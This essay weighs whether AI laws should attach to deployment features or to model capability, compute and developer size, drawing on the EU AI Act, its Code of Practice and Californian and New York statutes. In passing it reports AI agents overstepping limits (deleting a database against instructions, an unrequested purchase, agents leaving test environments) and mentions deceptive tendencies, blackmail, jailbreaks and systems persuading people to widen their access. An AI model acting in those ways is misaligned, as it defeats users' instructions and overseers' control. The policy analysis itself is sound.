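# Should AI rules target deployment features or model capability?

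## What a rule on AI can attach to

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) through laws that require companies to test, document, disclose or limit what they build and sell. Every such law has a trigger, the fact that brings a product or company under it. In American banking law, for example, having $250 billion or more in assets brings a bank under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. For the most advanced AI, lawmakers have mostly chosen facts about the model or its developer, such as the amount of computation used in training, test results, or the developer's size. They could instead choose features that a company gives an AI system when deploying it, such as lasting memory, the ability to run code, access to an email account, or a way to make payments. The choice determines which firms the law covers and influences which products firms build.

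### Inside a deployed system

Suppose an office manager at a letting agency asks an AI assistant to find the roofer's latest email and accept the quote. The request goes first to the scaffold, the software around the model that runs its tools, memory and step-by-step loop. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools. The model is a very large set of numbers, its trained parameters, arranged in a fixed architecture, and it only produces output such as text. Here it outputs the name of the mail-search tool and some search terms. The scaffold confirms that the agency allows searches and runs one through a connector, a link that lets an AI system read from or write to an outside service. The mail service returns the roofer's message, and the scaffold passes it to the model, which produces a reply and an instruction to send it. The agency's permission settings determine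 whether the assistant sends the reply at once or waits for the manager to approve it.

An AI agent is an AI system that works through such a loop with limited human direction. The term has no legal definition in Europe. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, notes broad agreement that an agent must be able to take in information from its environment and act in response. The Commission considers the definitions of "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" in the EU's AI Act wide enough to cover agents.

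Different parties control different parts of this chain. The model provider trains the parameters. The system provider, sometimes the same firm (as with OpenAI and ChatGPT), writes the scaffold and decides which tools come with the product. The letting agency is the deployer, which puts the system to use and chooses which accounts to connect and what the assistant may do in them. The user writes the request and decides whether to click "approve". The mail company decides what outside software may do on its servers, and it may have no contract with anyone who built the AI. The AI Act attaches duties to some of these roles. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines a deployer in its table of definitions as anyone using an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A person who connects an assistant to a private bank account at home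 is therefore not a deployer, and any duties have to fall on a company earlier in the chain.

Legal duties differ for AI models and AI systems, so lawyers need to know where one ends and the other begins. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that official definitions are often ambiguous and inconsistent, particularly about this boundary. They propose that a model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture, and that a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Under these definitions, the capacity to act belongs to the system. Two of their cases illustrate how a rule that targets only the model or only the system can miss a fault in the other. In China, a court convicted the developers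 of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the behaviour. In Italy, the data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used in training, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures, although the data may have stayed inside the model.

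### Why capability and access work together

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguish capabilities, affordances and permissions, which people often confuse. A capability is what a system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and enough resources. An affordance is something in the system's surroundings that lets it affect the world, such as internet access or a login. A permission is an authorisation to use an affordance in a particular way. For example, an assistant may be able to open a social media site and read posts but lack permission to publish, or it may have permission to publish but no access to the site.

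Capability and affordance are complements, in the economist's sense that more of one raises the effect of having more of the other. The most persuasive writer among AI models sends no email if nobody has connected it to a mail server. A weak model with a mailbox can send email, but its designers can hold the damage down, for instance by limiting it to ten messages a day and to people already in the address book. Give the same mailbox, without limits, to a highly capable model and it can run a convincing fraud against every contact at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity*, write the potential of an autonomous system to cause consequential effects as a function of five things:

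Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here C is capability, A autonomy, X external access, P persistence and S strategic competence. They deliberately leave g unspecified, and they warn against simply multiplying the factors, since a single action by a system with little autonomy can still do lasting harm. Two incidents that Stix and colleagues describe support this. In one, an AI system deleted an entire database after its user had told it not to modify the code. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Both incidents required write access but no unusual skill.

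Where capable models are scarce, controlling who builds them does much to control the harm. Where anyone can rent one cheaply, access is the factor that still varies from product to product, so a rule on access has more to act on. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that a model with modest ability becomes a powerful agent inside a loop with tools and persistent memory (information kept from one session for use in later ones), so the capability lies in the scaffold as much as in the model. If that is right, a capability test also has to address affordances, because the tester must choose which tools to test with.

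Two arguments support monitoring the model even if rules target deployment features. First, access limits might fail. Stix and colleagues, who favour limits on affordances, concede that much more advanced systems might persuade people to grant them further access, or get round the limits in ways nobody foresees. Second, some dangers arise before any customer has a product. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point to deceptive tendencies that may emerge during training, the theft of algorithmic secrets, and powerful models that a developer uses only in-house. A rule that applies only once a company ships a connector would come too late for all of these.

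### Five possible triggers

Training compute is the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The think tank Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* calls it the most common way for laws to define the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Any such threshold relies on an assumption of continuity, which *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) explains. If experience shows that every agent built with up to 10^24 FLOP is acceptable, a regulator assumes that agents close to that level are acceptable too, whatever else differs between them. If "close" means within a factor of ten, the threshold is 10^25. The paper finds this assumption reasonable for standard language models but weak for agents that reason and plan, because their performance depends heavily on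 inference compute, the arithmetic done while the model is answering.

A tested capability is the most direct fact about a model that a rule could use. The leading developers already use capabilities in their voluntary policies. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define capability thresholds that call for stronger security and deployment controls. Stix and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's thresholds is the point at which a model could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. Capability thresholds are attractive because people fear what models can do, not how much computation goes into them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants the US Congress to have a federal centre develop a capability-based definition and keep it current. However, Stix and colleagues find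 no consensus on which capabilities would lead to a loss of human control, what those capabilities consist of, or at what level they become dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that if finding a dangerous property brings a firm under the law, the firm has a reason not to look for one.

A rule can apply to developers above a certain size rather than to their products. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that the list of such firms changes more slowly than the list of powerful models.

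Intended use is the purpose for which a firm supplies a system. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses is the largest example. It names eight areas, including education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and a system intended for a listed purpose in one of those areas comes under the Act's strict rules. After amendments in 2026, the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

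A deployment feature is an affordance that a rule names. Singapore's framework for agents comes close to naming affordances because it takes into account an agent's action-space, the range of actions that its tools and permissions allow. Features differ from uses. An assistant for drafting letters and one for screening job applicants may have identical tools and differ only in the provider's stated purpose. Two letter-drafting assistants may share a purpose even though only one can send the letters.

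None of these triggers determines the duty, meaning what the law then requires, so a statute can base its trigger on one thing and its duty on another. Ball and Ramakrishnan sketch a law that applies to any developer with at least one model above 10^26 FLOP and then regulates the whole company, including how it screens for staff who might sabotage it. Similarly, under the AI Act, training compute can bring a model under the systemic-risk rules, which require its provider to consider, among other things, how people will use the model in agents. A law could also do the reverse and require a test of the underlying model when a system includes a payment tool. Critics of a trigger are quite often objecting to the duty attached to it, and a lighter duty would answer their objection.

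### What makes a trigger good or bad

The first test of a rule's trigger is whether it tracks the harm the rule is meant to prevent. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of the state's governor, recommends choosing thresholds to suit the rule's purpose, such as exempting firms by headcount to protect start-ups or using test results to prevent misuse. The report sorts thresholds into four kinds, based on the developer, the cost, the model or the impact, and has no separate category for a system's tools and logins.

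A firm needs to know in advance whether a rule will cover it, and a regulator needs a way to check. The California report calls these criteria determination time and external verifiability, and the five triggers differ widely on both.

| Trigger | When the firm first knows | Who outside the firm can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, from its budget | Operators of the data centres, if they monitor use |
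| Tested capability | After development | Outside testers with access to the model |
| Developer size | When it plans its yearly spending | Auditors with access to the accounts |
| Deployment feature | At design, and again whenever a customer connects a new tool | Any customer, for visible features; few others, for background permissions |
| Intended use | Before sale for the stated purpose, after sale for the real one | Anyone who reads the marketing; hardly anyone, for use inside a company |

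Who controls the fact that triggers a rule is a separate question from who can see it. Only the model provider decides how much compute goes into training, but a deployer can add connectors to an assistant that the provider shipped without any. A rule that puts the duty on the provider would then penalize it for the deployer's choice. It also matters who decides whether a rule applies. Drawing on an earlier New York AI policy, the California report warns that few companies may show any sign of complying if they alone decide whether a rule covers them.

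Companies can also try to avoid each of these triggers. Developers could divide their research spending among several legal entities to keep each under $1 billion, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think the courts would handle this, since banking and labour law already treat firms under common control as one. A developer near a compute threshold can stop training just short of it. If a rule lists the uses it covers, a provider can describe its product more vaguely.

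The last consideration is whom the trigger wrongly catches or misses. According to the California report, a rule based on headcount could miss companies such as Anthropic and xAI and catch large established firms in other industries that are only trying AI out. A rule on uses can apply very widely. Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, on AI systems that make decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking, insurance and similar services. The bill counted subsidiary choices as decisions, so on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed to write an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm selects who sees the advertisement.

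### When a firm redesigns its product

The search for the cheapest escape follows a simple rule. Let C be the cost of complying, R the cost of redesigning the product so that it falls outside the law, and V the value the firm loses because the new product is worse, all over the same period. The firm redesigns when

C > R + V

and if several redesigns would do, it picks the one with the lowest R + V.

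Suppose a new law covers any AI assistant with a direct connection to an email account, and complying would cost one provider $12 million over three years (all figures here are invented). The provider could remove the connection and leave users to paste drafts into their mail program themselves. That would cost less than complying, at $2 million for engineering and $6 million in lost sales from customers who leave. The provider could instead replace the connection with a web browser in which the user has already logged in to webmail. This would cost $3 million to build and $0.5 million in lost sales, because the browser is a little slower. At $3.5 million it is the cheapest option, and the assistant would still read and send email as before.

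Both redesigns escape the law, but only removing email access lowers the risk, so lawmakers should be content to see firms do that. The browser redesign escapes because of the law's wording. If the law covered any assistant able to send messages from a user's account, the provider would again have to choose between $8 million and $12 million. The size of the duty matters as much as the wording. If the law had required only a yearly report, costing $1 million over the three years, neither redesign would have saved the provider money, and the original wording would have kept the assistant covered.

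## The European Union's training-compute threshold

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, contains the best-known compute trigger now in force. The trigger applies to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other firms' products. According to the law firm DLA Piper, non-binding European Commission guidelines put the starting point for such a model at roughly 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers must document these models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also address dangers such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Whether a provider has these heavier duties usually depends on whether its model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

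### How a model crosses the line

The Act's formal test for systemic risk is capability. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, an online guide entry with the Act's wording as of 27 July 2026, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities". The European Commission's *Recital 111*, an explanatory paragraph preceding the Act's articles, describes these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would need tests to establish that a model has them, and a provider could dispute the tests for months. As a shortcut, Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise. A model below that threshold can still qualify on its test results, and its provider must then notify the Commission, as it would for a model above the threshold.

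The count is cumulative. Under Recital 111, it includes pre-training (the long main run, in which a language model learns to predict text), fine-tuning (later training that adjusts its behaviour) and the generation of synthetic data (training text that another model writes). Engineers often estimate the total by allowing six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) the model trains on, and two per parameter for each token a model generates. The table applies this method to an invented model with 200 billion parameters.

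| Activity | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 7 trillion tokens | 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (7 × 10^12) | 8.40 × 10^24 |
| A 500-billion-parameter model writes 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text | 2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^12 | 1.00 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning, in which the model writes 600 billion tokens of practice answers and trains on them | (2 + 6) × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^11) | 0.96 × 10^24 |
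| Total | | 1.036 × 10^25 |

Pre-training alone would leave this model below the threshold, but the total is 3.6% over it. The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission, counted from when the model meets the condition or the provider learns that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, providers are expected to know before training ends because large runs take so much planning. Alternatively, the provider could remove half a trillion tokens from pre-training, about 7% of the text, and finish at 9.76 × 10^24 FLOP. The model would probably be almost as good, and the provider would have no presumption to rebut. The change would cost so little that it would save money even if compliance were cheap.

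A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument poorly substantiated, it rejects the argument and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines limit this argument. DLA Piper explains that the provider's evidence must concern what the model can do, and that showing adequate safeguards is not enough. The firm expects this to be difficult, since the provider may have to prove that certain abilities have not emerged and will not emerge.

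Under the guidelines, a provider probably cannot escape the duties by releasing a very large model without tools, because withholding tools looks more like a safeguard than a limit on the model's ability.

### Designation below the line

The Commission can also classify a model by decision, on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider seven criteria in an annex to the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. Some describe how the provider built the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute, which can be represented by the cost, duration or energy use of training. Another covers the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences. The two criteria on reach are the number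 of registered end users and the model's impact on the EU's market, which the Commission presumes is high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model.

Point (e) comes closest to deployment features. It covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and "the tools it has access to". The European Commission goes further in its online FAQ answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, writing that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" for designation. It adds that its thinking on agents is preliminary.

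Point (e) can be read as giving tools more or less weight. The annex places tools under capability evaluations, and the scaffold supplies them, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that they matter only for what they reveal about the model in tests. Recital 111 lists tools as a separate factor, alongside the number of users. This supports a broader reading, under which a provider that connects its model to many outside services could face designation because of the connections themselves. The Commission's statement is compatible with both readings. Neither settles what happens when a customer adds the tools, since designation applies to the model and therefore to its provider.

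A practical weakness of this route as a feature trigger is that the annex sets no threshold for the number of tools or the level of autonomy. A provider therefore cannot tell from its product plans whether a new connector will lead to designation. Once designated, it must wait six months to ask for a reassessment and must give detailed new reasons.

### Features in the duties

Deployment features carry more weight once a model is under the rules. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a voluntary Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. The chapter on systemic risk is available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code has advantages, though lawyers disagree about how large they are. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) states that a provider who follows the Code has a presumption of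 conformity with the Act. European Parliament Research notes that only a harmonised standard, a technical standard the Commission has formally requested, can give that presumption. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models.

Appendix 1.3.3 of the chapter lists thirteen "affordances and other systemic risk sources". One is access to tools "(including other AI models/systems)", computing power, or physical systems such as critical infrastructure. Another is "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)". When companies build or deploy a system, they decide its access, its level of oversight, and its scalability, such as how many copies can run in parallel.

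Other entries cover the provider's distribution strategy, how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails or steal it, and weak security in the surrounding infrastructure. The list also includes the number of business and end users, counting people who use the model through another firm's product. The remaining entries are the balance between attackers and defenders, the vulnerability of the environment the model affects, interactions with other AI systems, poor explainability, and use for tasks the model does not suit. Lasting memory and payment have no entries of their own, but a payment method surely counts as a tool, and the list is explicitly open-ended.

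Providers use the list when identifying a model's risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the Code requires them to consider the model's tendencies and affordances as well as its capabilities. They must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the evaluations have to draw out what the model can do in practice, including inside an agent that uses tools over many actions.

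The Code also requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points that each provider defines. It suggests defining them by time, training compute, inference compute, user access or affordances. A provider could therefore commit to retesting whenever it gives a model a new kind of tool. A deployment feature would then trigger only a test, and only at a company that already has systemic-risk duties.

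The result is a hybrid in which scale triggers duties that take features into account. The table compares three products, including two versions of the letting agency's assistant.

| Product | Do the systemic-risk duties apply to the model? | Does the Code call for an assessment of tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat window without tools, model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes, by presumption | Yes, including software that others could foreseeably add |
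| Assistant connected to the agency's mailbox, same model | Yes, by presumption | Yes |
| Assistant connected to the agency's mailbox, model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP | Only if the model matches the most advanced ones or the Commission designates it | Only if the duties apply |

An attacker who hijacked the assistant could read the same tenants' emails whichever model the assistant used, though the larger model might do more with them.

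The chapter's preamble acknowledges part of the problem. The chapter applies only to model providers, not to AI systems, yet it expects those providers to consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the system's architecture and the software around the model. They have to document how the model fits into AI systems only as far as they know, and a provider that rents out its model to thousands of software firms may know very little.

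### The case for counting compute

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets out the standard argument for using compute. Governments can detect it, because a large training run needs a data centre and a great deal of electricity, and they can measure it as a single number. They can also deny access to it by restricting chip sales, though this matters more for export controls than for a training-compute threshold. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. In one set of experiments, software used signals such as power use and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs.

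A large training run is hard to hide in principle. In practice the EU relies on what companies report, and Ansari finds that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking the figures. Researchers have not systematically tested the detection software against customers who disguise their training, and it is less accurate when a developer spreads a run across several cloud providers. Even so, invoices, electricity bills or any of many employees could expose a false report about a training run. By contrast, a firm can switch on a connector in an afternoon and leave much less evidence.

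The compute threshold also keeps the number of regulated firms small. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. A rule for any product that can run code or send messages would reach far more companies, most of them small firms that add a few tools to a rented model. Very few of them could carry out the risk assessments that the Code describes.

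The other advantage is that the Commission can begin asking questions months before customers see the model or choose tools for it, because the provider knows the model's total training compute from its training plan.

### Staying under the line

The strongest objections to the threshold concern models that are more capable than their training compute suggests. *Beyond Training* reports four techniques, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos, that let a developer reach frontier ability while staying below a training threshold. The EU has partly addressed three of them.

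If a company fine-tunes a smaller model that it also pre-trained, Recital 111 counts the compute from both runs toward the total. If it fine-tunes someone else's model, the Commission's guidelines generally treat it as the provider of a new model once it uses more than a third of the original's training compute. A firm that spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP fine-tuning another company's 9 × 10^24 FLOP model would therefore not become a provider, although the combined 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the Act's threshold of 10^25. The Commission can still decide case by case that a change is significant. DLA Piper reports having seen institutions markedly alter an openly available model's capabilities with a fairly small data set and far less than a third of its compute.

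A developer can also reuse components of existing models, so that a new training run starts with much of the learning already done. Under the guidelines, the training compute of a distilled model, which learns from a larger model's outputs, includes the compute used to train the larger model. Similarly, a quantized model, which stores the same parameters with less precision, includes the original model's training compute. In model expansion, the developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, which takes less compute than starting again at full size. The word "cumulative" should mean that the original run counts too, at least where the same company did both runs.

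The EU's compute count does not capture above-optimal inference scaling, in which the developer trains a smaller model than usual and has it do far more computation for each answer. The model might write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce dozens of answers from which the system picks the best. *Beyond Training* gives an example in which an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that uses this method. The hundredfold saving is illustrative, but the method certainly reduces the training compute needed for a given ability. Developers can also compress abilities that used to need a data centre into models that run on consumer hardware.

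The training-compute count excludes inference. For the hypothetical 200-billion-parameter model, generating one token takes about 4 × 10^11 FLOP, so an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes 4 × 10^16. A billion such answers would use 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold, and none of it would count towards the training total.

Adding inference compute to the total would be an imperfect fix. A provider can state its training compute once, but inference compute depends on how many people use the model and how long they let it run, and deployers make some of those decisions. A cap on compute per answer would be easier to apply, though it would regulate how companies serve models rather than the models themselves. *Beyond Training* concludes that training thresholds remain useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look but cannot regulate what happens after training.

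### How many models, and where to put the line

A fixed threshold also covers more models each year. Ansari reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, so ordinary commercial models cross a threshold two or three years after frontier models do. In a July 2025 statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the Code, the chairs wrote that the threshold applied to a handful of models when the Act passed, but that estimates suggested it would cover hundreds within a few years. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. That list should replace the estimates with a count.

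Ansari cites a proposal from Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the figure also used in American frontier laws, and to review it periodically. If growth continued at the same pace, one such increase would restore the threshold's original selectivity for only about 20 months. The chairs also suggested a quick way to contest the presumption, thresholds based on capability, and a public commitment to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

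The Commission can change the threshold without a new law. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary through delegated acts, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the member states can block. The Act sets no formula or timetable for these changes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left the threshold at 10^25.

Raising the threshold would mean fewer mid-sized developers had to prepare safety reports for models that no longer lead the field, but small models that use a lot of compute at inference would fall even further below it. Regulators would then depend more on designating those models under the criteria in Annex XIII.

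### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but European Parliament Research notes that the fines for their providers did not. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) describes the change as making Brussels the world's top AI regulator. DLA Piper notes that providers who put a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

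The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Office can investigate providers and require them to correct a breach or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about its provider, and the scientific panel can send it alerts. Citizens have no right to sue under the Act itself, so enforcement depends almost entirely on public authorities.

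Those authorities are short of specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had 125 staff in late 2025, against a target of 140, and only two of its six units deal with rules for agents. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, employs 30 people largely to study the risks of agents. The AI Office's senior technical staff earn between $52,000 and $109,000 in base pay, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. In October 2026, critics were still attacking the pace and resourcing of enforcement, even as Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, cited agents that had left their test environments (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

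Staffing affects the choice of trigger because a small office can check a compute figure against documents. Under the presumption, the provider must also prove that its model is an exception. To designate a model for its autonomy or tools, the office has to build the case itself, which may mean testing an agent on long tasks with realistic tools. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the Office has no clear source of the computing power such tests require.

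### Rules built around fixed artifacts

Gardhouse and colleagues see the threshold as one instance of a deeper problem they call artifact-centric governance. The Act regulates models and systems as separate technical objects and assumes that each has identifiable risks that a particular company can reduce. They argue that an agent's risks depend on where it operates, which tools it can reach and what its permissions allow, all of which can change after the model goes on sale. The Act has already classified the model by its compute and the system by its intended use, so if a customer later gives the agent a new login, the legal duties may not change even though the risk has increased.

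One of their examples shows how much the setting matters. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop, where it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked. Results in Anthropic's offices improved substantially with better models and more oversight, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. The same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Two trials with a vending machine cannot establish how agents behave in general. But the model was highly capable in both, and the results show that testing in one setting can be a poor guide to another, even when nobody has altered the system.

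Their criticism applies less well to the Code. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that it requires providers to test models with tools and scaffolding, and that some safeguards work best at the model level. For example, preventing a model from reproducing sensitive training data is more reliable than asking every agent developer to filter it out. But a model provider cannot foresee every combination of tools, permissions and surroundings that its customers will assemble.

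The Commission has also tried to make the Act's other classification, for high-risk systems, depend less on how providers label their products. Under draft guidelines from May 2026, a general-purpose AI system counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses in all its materials, including contracts and instructions. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if those materials show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This makes it harder for providers to avoid the classification through vague wording, although it still depends on what the system is for.

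Gardhouse and colleagues want rules on agents to address the tools, permissions and interfaces that shape what an agent does, but they do not propose a list of regulated features. They look to contract law, tort law and financial regulation, which already govern many of those settings. They also consider the approach of California and New York, which attach heavier duties to the developer instead of the model. That avoids having to classify each artifact, but they warn that it may miss highly capable agents from smaller companies.

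## American frontier rules based on developer size and listed abilities

California and New York now consider a developer's revenue as well as its models when deciding which companies have the heaviest duties. A bill in Congress would instead ban any AI system that has one of six listed traits, whoever built it. Both approaches respond to the main weakness of a pure compute threshold, which is that it misses capable models trained with relatively little computation.

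### From large models to large companies

California's legislators first tried to base their rules on the model. SB 1047, a 2024 bill from State Senator Scott Wiener, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. As Ball and Ramakrishnan recount, critics objected that computation gets cheaper every year, so the bill would soon cover models far behind the frontier. Legislators then added a second condition, that the training computation cost at least $100 million. Covered developers would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", defined as certain outcomes that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed in these duties and such a harm followed, the state's attorney general could have sued.

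Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024 and criticised its trigger in his veto message. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill applied regardless of whether a company deployed a system in a high-risk setting or gave it sensitive data. This is close to an argument for regulating deployment, but the legislature's next bill kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size.

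Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from models they use in-house. They can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

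New York ended up with nearly the same trigger as California. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computation for such models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

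Congress could still displace both laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call.

The switch from spending to revenue changes which companies have the heavier duties. Suppose a new laboratory spends $1.5 billion of investors' money on research in a year, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and sells nothing. California treats it as a frontier developer with the lighter duties, although its model may be as capable as any on the market. The revenue test also lags, so a company whose revenue jumps from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 has no heavier duties until January 2028. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger of $1 billion a year in research spending would catch both companies sooner, because it also counts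 what a firm plans to spend in the current year. Revenue has the advantage that auditors already certify it, whereas a company has some freedom to decide which salaries and computing bills count as research on advanced AI.

### The argument for covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan published their case in July 2025, before either governor had signed, and began with the failure of model triggers. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, and a much smaller model called o1-mini. o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet training it almost certainly took far less computation than SB 1047's threshold. Much of its strength came from the computation it used to answer.

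Software around the models widens the gap. A developer can split a hard task among dozens or hundreds of small models running in parallel. Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that such a group is safer than one large model. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In their example, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks sensitive knowledge about biological weapons and a much weaker model that has some. A rule that assesses each model separately would miss the danger of connecting them.

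Rules that target models also need to define what counts as a new model. If a law requires a safety report for each one, someone has to decide whether that includes a fine-tuned version or an old model in a better scaffold. The definition needs to cover major changes without requiring a report for every small adjustment.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reject rules on use as a way of handling frontier risk because such rules burden too many people and reach the wrong ones. Texas's HB 1709 would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses that use AI, except small ones, as well as from developers and distributors. Even an employer who used a language model to help draft a job description would plausibly have needed them. Businesses would have had to answer technical questions that expert researchers find difficult, and some would have decided not to use AI. Users also have little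 chance of spotting deceptive behaviour that a model picked up in training. A law that puts the duty on users makes little sense if the danger is that an assistant will blackmail them.

That leaves the developer as the target for regulation. Its models, security, staff and in-house systems affect one another, and regulators can assess them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with medicines. Regulators can approve medicines product by product because nothing a manufacturer does later normally makes a pill that has left the factory more dangerous. An AI service can become dangerous overnight, for example when somebody discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round the model's safeguards. The company running the service therefore has to keep monitoring it, much as a bank monitors its own processes.

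This approach makes the duties easier to write. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that covered developers disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies found in anything they train, store or deploy. Between those reports, a developer would disclose any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm, including putting an existing model into a new system. Nobody would need to settle whether the result was a new model. A developer that gave an existing assistant the power to run code on millions of customers' computers might therefore have to report the launch, even though the model had not changed.

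I find this a convincing reason to prefer companies to models as the trigger for frontier duties.

The argument is weaker against rules on deployment features. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise rules on purposes such as hiring and lending, and do not treat deployment features separately. A law covering AI systems with a payment tool would apply less widely than HB 1709, though it would still cover many small firms that could not assess a frontier model.

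### Small firms with powerful agents

The table applies the size triggers to five invented companies. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

| Company | Duties under the California and New York triggers | Duties under a $1 billion research-spending trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Established laboratory, $20 billion revenue, model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Heavier | Yes |
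| New laboratory, $1.5 billion research spending, no revenue, model at 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Lighter in California, none of the heavier ones in New York | Yes |
| Twelve-person firm selling an agent with email and payment tools, on a rented frontier model | None | None |
| The same firm and tools, on an open-weight model it runs itself | None | None |
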